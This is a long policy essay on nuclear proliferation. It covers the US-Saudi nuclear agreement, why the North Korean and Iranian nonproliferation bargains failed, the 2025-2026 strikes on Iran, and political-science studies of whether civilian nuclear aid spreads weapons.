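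A stronger argument for the agreement is that it would give the United States influence. Nephew argues that having American suppliers in every part of the programme would give the United States an effective veto over Saudi nuclear projects. He also likes that the study covers conversion, since a country with its own conversion plant could feed a secret enrichment site. The Center on Global Energy Policy describes a "hundred-year hug" of American rules and practices. Saudi Arabia has refused the gold standard for over ten years, so the realistic alternative may be a Saudi programme in which Washington has no say.

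Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, takes a middle position in Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026). An earlier Brookings proposal for reducing the risks included having Saudi Arabia invest in an enrichment operation in the United States instead of having its own. Iran once held a similar share in Eurodif, an enrichment consortium based in France, but never received enriched uranium from it, which may make Saudi Arabia wary of such an arrangement.

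Congress could also approve the agreement with conditions, such as barring exports until Saudi Arabia adopts the Additional Protocol. In 1985 it similarly held back export licences for China until the president could certify China's conduct. Conditional approval would be the best outcome on the evidence available. Supporters are right that the agreement does not hand over enrichment and that an American role is worth having, but none of their arguments requires leaving inspectors without a way to look for hidden sites. The risk is that Saudi Arabia would walk away, as it has before.

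### Would Russia or China supply enrichment instead?

Supporters often say that if the United States refuses, Russia or China will step in and ask for less. This is true for reactors. Saudi Arabia has asked state companies from both countries, along with KEPCO and France's EDF, to bid for its first two reactors, and China has helped it explore for uranium.

There is much less evidence that either country would supply enrichment technology. FDD found no public sign that either had offered Saudi Arabia enrichment or conversion, and Menton writes that neither has shown much interest in transferring such technology to its customers. Both belong to the NSG, and a Saudi enrichment plant would reduce Rosatom's fuel sales. Russia discussed selling Iran a centrifuge plant in 1995 but dropped the idea under American pressure. That suggests Russian restraint depends partly on American objections. The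 United States would find it harder to object after it had built an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia.

Pakistan is a more plausible supplier. It has centrifuges, does not belong to the NSG and signed a mutual defence agreement with Saudi Arabia in September 2025. The Center on Global Energy Policy says an exclusive arrangement with American suppliers would shut out partners such as Pakistan, Russia and China. Shutting them out would be a real benefit, but how long it lasted would depend on the classified letters. The bilateral safeguards would also struggle to find a secret centrifuge workshop supplied by Pakistan.

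### Will the agreement take effect?

Merkley and Markey introduced their resolution of disapproval on 15 October. On 1 December they expected the Senate to vote late that week or early the next, and The Jerusalem Post's *Vote on Trump's Saudi nuclear deal expected before December 13* gave a similar timetable. No vote had been reported by 5 December. Zengerle considered the resolution unlikely to win majorities in both chambers, and Trump could veto it if it passed. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, 2026) expected the agreement to come into force later in December.

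The IAEA's board must approve the bilateral safeguards agreement before cooperation can begin. Trump has also insisted since July that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The deal itself contains no such condition. Saudi officials have avoided arguing about his demand, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) predicted that they would wait for Trump to give way.

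Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. They could hold hearings, demand the side letters and try to attach conditions to exports, though Trump could veto any new law.

### Who else might ask for the same?

South Korea sought enrichment and reprocessing without waiting for the Saudi agreement. In November 2025 the Trump administration agreed to support a process covering both for civilian use, and talks continued into 2026. South Korea has a much better case than Saudi Arabia because it has many reactors, applies the Additional Protocol and has a real problem with used fuel. But in a 1992 declaration with North Korea, it promised not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants. North Korea broke that promise long ago. If South Korea now drops it too, the United States will find it harder to hold other allies to their own promises.

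Once the Saudi agreement is in force, the Emirates can argue on legal grounds that a neighbour has better terms, since a route to enrichment with American consent is more favourable than a ban. To enrich or reprocess, they would also have to change their own law, which has prohibited both since 2009.

The Emirates may decide that asking for terms like Saudi Arabia's isn't worth the trouble. Their promise not to enrich or reprocess has earned them goodwill, and they can buy fuel from several companies. But Barakah needs about 770,000 SWU a year, twice what the reactors Saudi Arabia has yet to order would need, and at 2026 spot prices an enrichment plant of that size could probably pay for itself. If the Emirates do ask, the United States will have to explain why a country with four working reactors and the Additional Protocol should accept stricter terms than Saudi Arabia, which has neither.

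## Why did the separation fail in North Korea and Iran?

North Korea and Iran both had offers of foreign power reactors, but both still developed their own means of making bomb material. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. Iran is not known to have built one, but in June 2025 it had enough highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs if enriched a little further. Both countries had accepted limits that inspectors could check, but the agreements behind those limits collapsed after several years.

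### The plutonium North Korea did not declare

The Soviet Union gave North Korea a small research reactor in the 1960s and trained its scientists. In 1985 it also promised power reactors if North Korea joined the NPT. North Korea joined that December, but the Soviet power reactors never came. Meanwhile, North Korean engineers were building their own reactor at Yongbyon, which started up in 1986. It had a graphite core and ran on natural uranium, like the British reactors of the 1950s, whose basic design was public. It could make about 6 kg of plutonium a year. The engineers built a reprocessing plant next to it, using chemistry that had been in print for decades. North Korea mined its own uranium and needed little from abroad, so suppliers had almost nothing to withhold.

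Safeguards inspections began only in 1992, years later than the treaty required. North Korea told the inspectors that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. They wiped surfaces inside the plant and sent the samples to laboratories that could date the work. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so whatever has built up since then gives the date:

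americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = e^(λt) − 1, where λ = ln 2 ÷ 14.3 and t is in years

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5 percent one year after separation, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. The samples pointed to separate batches in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The IAEA could therefore tell that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted, but not whether the difference was grams or kilograms. American intelligence agencies thought the undeclared plutonium might be enough for one or two bombs.

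In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two sites that appeared to hold the missing waste. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. It suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. The following spring its operators unloaded the reactor's roughly 8,000 fuel rods without letting inspectors record where each one had been, which destroyed the best remaining evidence of how much plutonium the reactor had made. The Clinton administration was considering an attack on Yongbyon when former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and found the government willing to negotiate.

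### Two reactors in exchange for a freeze

The Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed in Geneva on 21 October 1994, was an unusually direct attempt to trade dangerous technology for useful technology. North Korea agreed to shut down its reactor, stop building two larger ones, close the reprocessing plant and keep the fuel rods under inspection. In return, an American-led consortium would build two light-water reactors with a total capacity of about 2 gigawatts by a target date of 2003. Until the first one was running, North Korea would get 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year.

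Light-water reactors also make plutonium. By the earlier estimate, two large ones would produce about 460 kg a year, far more than the reactor at Yongbyon. But North Korea would have had to import the enriched fuel they need, and inspectors would notice the shutdown required to unload it. North Korea also had to dismantle its old reactors and its reprocessing plant by the time the consortium finished the second new reactor.

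The freeze on plutonium lasted eight years, with inspectors living at Yongbyon. It also stopped work on the two larger reactors, which North Korea never completed. By American estimates, they could have made about 200 kg of plutonium a year, or 25 significant quantities.

The consortium never completed its reactors either. South Korea and Japan were to pay most of the roughly $4.6 billion cost. North Korea objected to a South Korean design, and the two sides did not sign a supply contract until December 1995. In 1996 a North Korean submarine ran aground on a spying mission in the South, and in 1998 North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan. Each incident delayed work or funding. Workers poured the first concrete for the reactor buildings in August 2002, when the first reactor was at least five years from completion.

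Inspection would probably have caused another delay. The consortium could not deliver the main nuclear components until the IAEA had verified North Korea's original declaration. The agency expected verification to take three or four years, and North Korea refused to let it start early. The United States would also have needed a 123 agreement with North Korea, which Congress was unlikely to welcome.

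### North Korean cheating or American delay?

While the freeze was in force, North Korea bought centrifuges from Khan's network. In October 2002 American officials visited Pyongyang and accused it of running a secret enrichment programme. They believed the North Koreans had admitted it, though North Korea later denied this. The consortium stopped the oil shipments that December. North Korea then removed the IAEA's seals and cameras, expelled the inspectors and, on 10 January 2003, announced it was leaving the NPT. It reprocessed the 8,000 fuel rods, which held roughly 25 kg of plutonium. It exploded its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006.

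Those who blame North Korea argue that it never meant to give up the bomb. It had concealed plutonium before it had any deal with the United States. In the Agreed Framework, it also agreed to keep its 1992 promise to South Korea not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants. The enrichment programme that American officials had alleged did exist. In November 2010, North Korea showed the visiting American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges.

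Those who blame the United States argue that North Korea bought centrifuges as insurance because the United States was not keeping its commitments. Republicans, who disliked the agreement, won control of Congress less than three weeks after it was signed. The oil often arrived late, most economic sanctions stayed in place until 2000, and the reactors fell years behind schedule. In January 2002 President Bush named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil".

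Both accounts are partly right. American delay cannot explain the undeclared plutonium of 1992, and it was a poor excuse for buying centrifuges. But North Korea was probably still years from enriching much uranium in 2002, and by 2007 American intelligence officials had become less certain how far the programme had got in 2002. The plutonium was already in the fuel rods, and North Korea would later make its first bomb from plutonium, not enriched uranium. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments without another way to keep the plutonium in the rods under seal, and so lost a working limit on plutonium over an enrichment breach that was not yet urgent.

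### Iran's reactor and its enrichment plants

Iran did get its reactor, at Bushehr. A German company had started building it under the shah, and Russia agreed in 1995 to finish it. The United States tried for years to stop the project, fearing that it would train Iranian specialists and provide cover for secret purchases. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed two other sites that were much more worrying, an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz and a heavy-water plant near Arak. Russia and Iran agreed in 2005 that Bushehr's used fuel would go back to Russia, and the United States largely dropped its objections to the reactor.

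Bushehr has run on Russian fuel since 2011. IAEA inspectors visited it in September 2026, when it was the only Iranian nuclear facility they could enter, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports a plan to move used fuel to a new dry store in early 2027, so some of it is evidently still at the site. If most of the used fuel has stayed in Iran, it contains perhaps two or three tonnes of plutonium, or hundreds of significant quantities. Iran separated plutonium in laboratory experiments in the 1990s, but it has no known reprocessing plant, so diplomats have worried much less about this plutonium than about a few hundred kilograms of uranium.

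Iran has always said that its enrichment is peaceful. According to PBS, the IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003. If they are right, a foreign reactor with foreign fuel could never have given Iran everything it wanted.

### What the 2015 deal achieved

By 2015 the United States and the five other powers negotiating with Iran had stopped insisting that it give up enrichment and settled for limiting it. For 15 years, Iran could not enrich uranium above 3.67 percent or hold more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. BBC's *Weapons, money and ships* compares these limits with later terms. Iran also agreed to run only 5,060 first-generation centrifuges for ten years, to stop enriching at Fordow, a plant under a mountain, and to apply the Additional Protocol.

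The purpose of these limits was to lengthen Iran's "breakout time", the time it would need to produce one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium after deciding to do so. At a little over 0.8 SWU each, the permitted centrifuges could do about 4,200 SWU of work a year. The 300 kg limit applied to uranium hexafluoride, and that amount contains 203 kg of uranium. Enriching all of it from 3.67 to 90 percent would take about 560 SWU and yield 7.7 kg of weapons-grade uranium. Iran would have to make the other 20 kg of a significant quantity from natural uranium, which would take about 4,170 SWU. The total is about 4,700 SWU, or about 13 months of work. American officials said breakout would take at least a year, compared with two or three months before the deal.

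The limit on Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium mattered as much as the limit on its centrifuges. With plenty of uranium already enriched to 5 percent, the same centrifuges could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in less than five months.

President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was withdrawing from the deal, and he brought back sanctions. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did nothing about Iran's missiles. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency monitored Iran's commitments under the deal's terms until 8 May 2019, when Iran began to abandon them one by one. In February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out any of them, including the Additional Protocol. That April, after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent.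 In June 2022 it removed the cameras that the IAEA had installed under the deal, and the agency permanently lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made.

The deal only postponed the problem, as its critics say, because from 2031 Iran could have enriched as much uranium as it liked under inspection. But the American withdrawal did not produce stricter limits. Iran reached 60 percent enrichment ten years before the 3.67 percent cap was due to end, with fewer inspections than the deal had required.

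### Enough uranium for ten bombs

The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. At 60 percent, this uranium would contain 264.5 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. The agency noted that no other non-nuclear-weapon member of the NPT had produced highly enriched uranium.

Iran also held much larger amounts of uranium at lower enrichment levels. The table shows the maximum yield from each part of the stock, calculated with the earlier formula and assuming tails of 0.25 percent.

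| Enriched up to | Stock on 13 June 2025 | Significant quantities at 90% | Work left for each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,391 kg | 1.7 | 3,050 SWU |
| 5% | 6,024 kg | 11.5 | 1,620 SWU |
| 20% | 184 kg | 1.5 | 530 SWU |
| 60% | 441 kg | 10.6 | 130 SWU |

All this uranium could in theory supply about 25 bombs, but the 60 percent material is the most urgent problem because it needs so little further enrichment. Before the strikes, Iran's plants could do 130 SWU in less than a day. A much smaller plant would also be enough. By the earlier figures for Iran's best centrifuges, about 160 of them could do the work for one bomb in a month, not counting setup time. Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges of various types installed in June 2025.

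### What the strikes destroyed

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had failed for years to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency it intended to set up another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, striking three nuclear sites.

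The attacks wrecked much of Iran's known enrichment industry. The IAEA used satellite images to report direct hits on the underground halls at Natanz, and it expected very significant damage at Fordow. Bombs also hit workshops that made centrifuge parts and the area of a plant at Isfahan where Iran could turn uranium into metal, a step towards making a weapon.

There is much less reason to think the attacks destroyed the uranium. On the first day, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told the IAEA that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. The agency and Western governments believe most of the uranium enriched to 60 percent survived, according to ThePrint, and diplomats have said much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan.

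The attacks also ended most inspections. Inspectors had been inside Fordow on 10 June and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June, and they had verified all but 8 kg of the 60 percent stock. The IAEA withdrew its staff for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo that September on how to resume inspections, but Britain, France and Germany had already moved to restore UN sanctions over Iran's violations of the 2015 deal. The sanctions returned on 28 September, and Iran said it would suspend the new arrangement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Iran formally ended the arrangement in November.

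On 28 February 2026, two days after indirect American-Iranian talks in Geneva, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz, a heavy-water plant and a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. It mentions no damage to the uranium stockpile, and the agency wrote that it could give no information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts.

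In its November 2026 report, the IAEA said it did not know the exact location of Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether the plant held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats think the plant is in the tunnel network where Iran stored its most highly enriched uranium. Satellite images have shown regular traffic at the tunnel entrance. Iran says both the plant and the tunnels were attacked, and has not let anyone check.

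Trump told reporters in November that he would bomb Iran again because "long term, it's the only answer", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Before the June 2025 strikes, Iran had the plants to finish enriching a bomb's worth of uranium within days, and it probably cannot enrich on anything like that scale now. But a secret programme would need only some of the 60 percent uranium, a few hundred surviving centrifuges and a hidden room, and inspectors have lost track of the uranium and the centrifuges. Outsiders could see part of Iran's programme before the strikes, but they now cannot tell how much of it is left.

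### A truce without a nuclear agreement

Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April 2026, and on 17 June Trump and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum to end the war. The memorandum settled little, as Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) shows. Iran repeated its promise not to build nuclear weapons. The two governments agreed that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, by a method and timetable still to be negotiated. They left enrichment for a final deal, due within 60 days unless both sides agreed to an extension. Until then, Iran was to maintain the "status quo" of its nuclear programme, which nobody outside Iran could verify.

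Diluting Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium to 5 percent would help, because the work needed for each bomb would rise from 130 SWU to about 1,620, and Iran would need a much larger plant to do it quickly. But Stricker, who has written with Albright on nuclear smuggling, told Fortune (2026) that Iran could reverse the dilution, and asked why it should be necessary if the aim was to remove or destroy the uranium. Shipping the uranium abroad would be safer, but Iran's security chief insists that it will not leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

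Fighting resumed within two weeks. The United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated, though negotiators kept meeting (Davenport, 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). Trump had suggested in June that he would accept a 15-year suspension of enrichment instead of a permanent ban, while Iran wanted a shorter suspension. By October it was unclear whether Washington still demanded zero enrichment in a final deal, according to Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026). On 12 November Trump wrote that the United States did not need a deal and moved Vice-President JD Vance, who had been leading the effort, to domestic matters.

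The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The board had put this off several times since June 2025 to give Iran a chance to cooperate. A similar report in 2006 led to binding orders and sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against the report, and either can veto action in the council. Pezeshkian has said Iran will accept inspections again only as part of a wider agreement.

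### Technology, broken bargains and motive

Both countries got around the suppliers' restrictions on technology. North Korea could build a plutonium programme from published designs and its own uranium, and Iran began with centrifuge technology that had leaked from Urenco. But neither country is known to have made bomb material in a power reactor that a foreign supplier built. The consortium never finished the North Korean reactors, and Bushehr's plutonium remains in used fuel. The separation failed because a government could accept a reactor, or the promise of one, and still build enrichment or reprocessing plants elsewhere.

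Broken agreements explain much of the timing. North Korea restarted its reactor within months of losing the oil, and Iran passed the 3.67 percent limit in July 2019, fourteen months after the United States left the deal. The blame differs, because North Korea was secretly pursuing enrichment before the oil deliveries stopped, whereas Iran was keeping within the main limits on its uranium when the United States withdrew.

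The best explanation for why reactors did not persuade North Korea and Iran to forgo enrichment and reprocessing is that both countries wanted security, which electricity could not provide. Unlike South Korea and Taiwan, they had no American protection to lose, and the United States was one of the threats they feared. North Korea had also lost the Soviet Union as an ally by 1991.

Iran's motive is harder to read. It spent more than twenty years with a growing ability to make bomb material and apparently did not build a bomb, which suggests that it valued both the option to build one and what it could get for limiting that option. A bargain could satisfy that motive, and one largely did from 2016 to 2018. The attacks may have changed Iran's thinking, because its leaders can see that the United States and Israel bombed Iran when it was close to having a bomb but have not attacked North Korea,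 which has bombs. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* argues that force cannot remove Iran's ability to build a weapon, and that an agreement with clear benefits for Iran is the best way to discourage it from building one.

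## Did spreading reactors spread nuclear weapons?

Power reactors now run in 31 countries, but only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons. None of the ten made its first bomb from the fuel of a commercial power reactor. Civilian nuclear help may still have encouraged weapons programmes indirectly, though statistical studies have reached conflicting conclusions about this. There is much stronger evidence that help with enrichment and reprocessing spread weapons than that reactors did.

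### Fewer nuclear powers than Kennedy feared

In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President John F. Kennedy told reporters that an American president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". He was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests and warning of what could happen if the talks failed.

By the end of the 1970s, at most eight countries had nuclear weapons. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa secretly built six bombs, took them apart around 1990 and joined the NPT in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan built no nuclear weapons of their own, but they inherited Soviet ones when the Soviet Union broke up and then sent them to Russia.

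Seven of the 31 countries with power reactors have nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea have weapons but no power reactors.

The table shows where the ten countries that built bombs got the material for the first one.

| Country | First bomb | Material | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Plutonium and HEU | Military production reactors at Hanford and enrichment plants at Oak Ridge |
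| Soviet Union | 1949 | Plutonium | Military production reactor in the Urals |
| Britain | 1952 | Plutonium | Mainly military production reactors at Windscale |
| France | 1960 | Plutonium | Production reactor at Marcoule that also made a little electricity |
| China | 1964 | HEU | Enrichment plant at Lanzhou, begun with Soviet help |
| Israel | about 1967 | Plutonium | French-built "research" reactor at Dimona |
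| India | 1974 | Plutonium | CIRUS, the Canadian research reactor |
| South Africa | about 1979 | HEU | Pilot enrichment plant at Valindaba |
| Pakistan | by 1990 | HEU | Centrifuge plant at Kahuta, and perhaps HEU from China |
| North Korea | 2006 | Plutonium | Home-built reactor at Yongbyon |

The countries that used plutonium also needed a reprocessing plant, so every one of these programmes went through one of the two sensitive steps.

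France came closest to using power reactors to build nuclear weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) describes how French officials chose a design that could make weapons-grade plutonium without foreign supplies, then used such reactors for both electricity and bombs. Britain's Calder Hall plant also served both purposes, but it opened in 1956, four years after the first British nuclear test. North Korea's reactor was supposedly for electricity too, but satellite images from the early 2000s showed no power lines running to it.

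A government with other ways to get bomb material has good reasons not to use its commercial reactors. Their plutonium is less suitable for weapons, inspectors count the fuel, and unloading it early means losing electricity. But South Africa, India and Pakistan all used their nuclear power programmes to justify enrichment or reprocessing plants that later made bomb material.

### Studies that blame nuclear aid

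A nuclear power programme might also train the engineers a weapons programme needs, or create a nuclear establishment that lobbies for nuclear weapons. A list of where the plutonium came from would miss these effects, so political scientists have looked for them by comparing many countries over many years.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete a bomb, especially if they faced a security threat. This was true even of help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a power reactor. Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof" and that suppliers should reconsider how much they give. His 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*, separated the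 agreements by type and again found a link between agreements on nuclear power and the pursuit of weapons.

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, counted only "sensitive" assistance from governments: helping design or build a weapon, supplying a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or helping with an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. He did not count power reactors or training. He found twelve recipients between 1945 and 2000. Three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had a bomb by 2000, compared with six of the other 144 countries in his data.

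He then estimated how much such help changes the risk that a country gets the bomb in a given year, holding other things equal. His statistical model has the form:

risk = baseline risk × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a characteristic of the country, such as its wealth or whether it has received sensitive help, and each b measures how much that characteristic matters. For sensitive help, b is 2.093. Since exp(2.093) is 8.1, a country that received help had about eight times the risk of a similar country that did not. The standard error is 0.641, which gives a 95 percent range of about two to 28 times. The effect is therefore fairly certain to be an increase, but its size is uncertain.

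One objection is that countries ask for a reprocessing plant because they already want a bomb. Kroenig tried to account for this in two ways. First, he matched each observation of a country that received help with one of a similar country that did not, using wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and several other measures. The estimated effect rose to a more than thirteenfold increase in risk. Second, he looked only at the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, and help still multiplied the risk by more than four.

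The second comparison is the better answer, because researchers can't tell from measurable traits how badly a government wants a bomb. But it doesn't remove the problem entirely, since a government determined enough to persuade France or China to help it may also be determined enough to succeed by itself.

Individual cases make Kroenig's result easier to believe. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig 2010) recounts that France helped Israel from 1959 to 1965, and that Israel had probably built a weapon by 1967. The French built the Dimona reactor and its reprocessing plant, handed over a weapon design and let Israelis watch French nuclear tests. Chinese technicians stayed at Pakistan's enrichment plant until it was fully working.

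The suppliers helped China, Israel and Pakistan deliberately, and their help was closer to military aid than to careless sales of civilian technology. The Soviet Union lent China parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1958 to 1960, partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland. Kroenig finds that governments are more willing to give sensitive nuclear help to a country that shares an enemy with them. They are less willing if the recipient is much weaker than they are or if a superpower can put pressure on them.

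Kroenig's list also depends heavily on definitions. It leaves out Khan's theft of centrifuge designs from Urenco because no government supplied them. It also leaves out India, although by one account Western companies supplied India's reprocessing plant. It includes Egypt as a recipient of French help with reprocessing, though Kroenig says elsewhere that Egypt failed to get a bomb because suppliers turned it away. North Korea received Pakistani help from 1997, but made its first bomb with plutonium from a reactor it already had.

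A 2014 study by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined the technical help that the IAEA gives its members. Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing a collection that included the study, report its finding that this help makes nuclear weapons more likely to spread. Miller links weapons specifically to the agency's aid on the fuel cycle, which fits Kroenig's concern with enrichment and reprocessing better than Fuhrmann's broader concern.

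### The study that clears power reactors

Miller asked more narrowly whether countries with a power reactor in operation or under construction were more likely to seek or get nuclear weapons. From 1945 to 2009, 28 countries had such a reactor and never pursued weapons. They included Japan, both Germanys, Finland and Ukraine, none of which was in an especially safe region.

Seventeen countries pursued nuclear weapons after 1954, when the first power reactor began supplying a grid. Ten had a power programme during the pursuit, but only five had started one before pursuing weapons: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. War had halted work on Iran's reactor when its weapons programme began. Only Argentina already had a power reactor running when its pursuit began, and historians dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb.

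Miller compared how likely countries were to start a weapons programme in a given year. His data cover 1954 to 2000, with one observation per country per year.

| Power programme | Observations | Annual chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| No reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| Reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |
| No reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |

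In the bottom half of the table, the chance is two and a half times as high in countries that have or are building a reactor. But rich industrial countries are better able to build both reactors and bombs. Once Miller accounts for income and industry, the odds are only 40 percent higher, and the difference is not statistically significant. In the same model, industrial capacity multiplies the odds by about seven. In seven of his nine main models, the estimated effect of a power programme is negative, though none of the estimates is statistically significant.

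Having a nuclear power programme did not clearly help countries finish a bomb either. Four of the nine countries with a power programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one.

The percentages in the table imply that only 15 weapons programmes started in the period Miller studied, one of them in a country with an operating reactor and about three more in countries that were building one. Miller acknowledges that such small numbers make a real effect hard to detect. A single case can also change the success rates. He counts North Korea as having no power programme because construction of the consortium's two reactors had barely begun. If it is counted as having one, the success rates become 50 percent with a power programme and about 29 percent without. His study is good evidence against a large effect of reactors, but it can't rule out a modest one.

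### How a power programme can hold a country back

Miller accepts that a nuclear power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build. He thinks this has mattered little because the programme also makes a bomb politically harder to build, in two ways.

A nuclear power programme attracts attention because foreign firms come and go, intelligence agencies have known sites and scientists to watch, and inspectors usually have a right to visit. Miller tested this with 60 declassified American assessments of countries that were seeking nuclear weapons. American agencies underestimated the weapons programme in 15 percent of assessments of countries with a power programme, compared with 52 percent for other countries. But they overestimated it in 48 percent of assessments in the first group and only 15 percent in the second, so they were not much more accurate about countries with power programmes.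 Power reactors seem to have made analysts more suspicious rather than better informed, though suspicion is still a problem for a government hoping to avoid notice.

The suspicion made American sanctions more likely. Countries seeking weapons faced American nuclear sanctions in 29 percent of years if they had a nuclear power programme, compared with 9 percent if they did not.

A power programme also gives a country more to lose by seeking nuclear weapons. When Miller wrote, only twelve countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so other countries using it had to import them. From the late 1940s, Sweden planned to make electricity in heavy-water reactors and take plutonium for bombs as a by-product. But its heavy water came from the United States, and using it for weapons would have broken the spirit of their agreement. Sweden also had too few reactors to justify a reprocessing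 plant on civilian grounds before 1975. By 1963 its nuclear officials had concluded that reactors running on American enriched uranium would be cheaper. Those reactors came with American inspections and made plutonium less suitable for bombs. Sweden gave up the bomb for other reasons too, but its power programme had become an obstacle to building one.

In 1977, Taiwanese officials met to discuss the American demand that they stop their sensitive nuclear work. Most said Taiwan had to agree, because nuclear plants would soon supply half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. After North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, Japan's nuclear industry opposed even discussing nuclear weapons, because it feared losing its reprocessing programme.

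Miller chose these cases to show that the mechanism is plausible, and he notes that they are easy cases because all the countries were friendly with the United States. In South Korea and Taiwan, it is hard to separate the threat of losing reactor fuel from the larger threat of losing American protection. Sweden is his most useful example because it was not a formal ally.

### Why the results differ

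The studies measure different things.

| Study | What it counts | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Civilian cooperation agreements of all kinds | More weapons programmes and more bombs |
| Kroenig | Government help with weapons, bomb material or sensitive plants | About eight times the risk of getting a bomb |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA technical aid | A higher probability of proliferation |
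| Miller | Power reactors operating or under construction | No significant difference |

A cooperation agreement is easy to sign and may lead to nothing. Miller notes that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. They include Libya, Iraq and Syria, which all sought nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's result may therefore reflect the kinds of governments that seek nuclear cooperation more than the effect of getting a reactor.

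Selection is a more serious problem for Fuhrmann than for Miller. A government that thinks it might one day want a bomb has a reason to sign many agreements and send many students abroad. Threatened governments have the strongest reason, so the link between aid and weapons programs would be strongest among them even if aid changed nothing. But Fuhrmann's interpretation also fits India, which accumulated reactors and trained staff before it decided to test. Selection and the effects of aid probably both contributed to the link, but we cannot tell from agreements alone how much each contributed.

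Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann's article in the same journal, in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, and Fuhrmann answered them. His disagreement with Kroenig matters for policy because restricting only enrichment and reprocessing is the right approach if sensitive help causes most of the danger, but leaves much of the danger in place if training and ordinary reactors are dangerous in themselves.

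Miller's study has selection problems too. Suppliers might have refused reactors to the countries most likely to misuse them, which would make reactors look safer than they are, though he found few examples. The United States tried to stop reactors in Libya and Iran but succeeded only in Libya, and both countries had already begun weapons programmes. Countries that choose nuclear power may also be less interested in weapons for reasons that nobody has measured.

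He suggests that Fuhrmann's findings and his own can both be right, because cancelling a cooperation agreement or some IAEA aid hurts a country very little, while cutting off fuel to its power stations could cripple its economy. A small programme would then give a country some of the knowledge without restraining it much. This explanation is sensible, but no one has tested it directly.

Kroenig's finding deserves the most weight, because sensitive help provides what a bomb-maker lacks and the cases show governments using it. Miller's result is reassuring only about reactors under the rules that existed. He attributes it largely to inspections, intelligence and the threat of sanctions, so it does not show that countries with reactors would have stayed just as peaceful without those restrictions.

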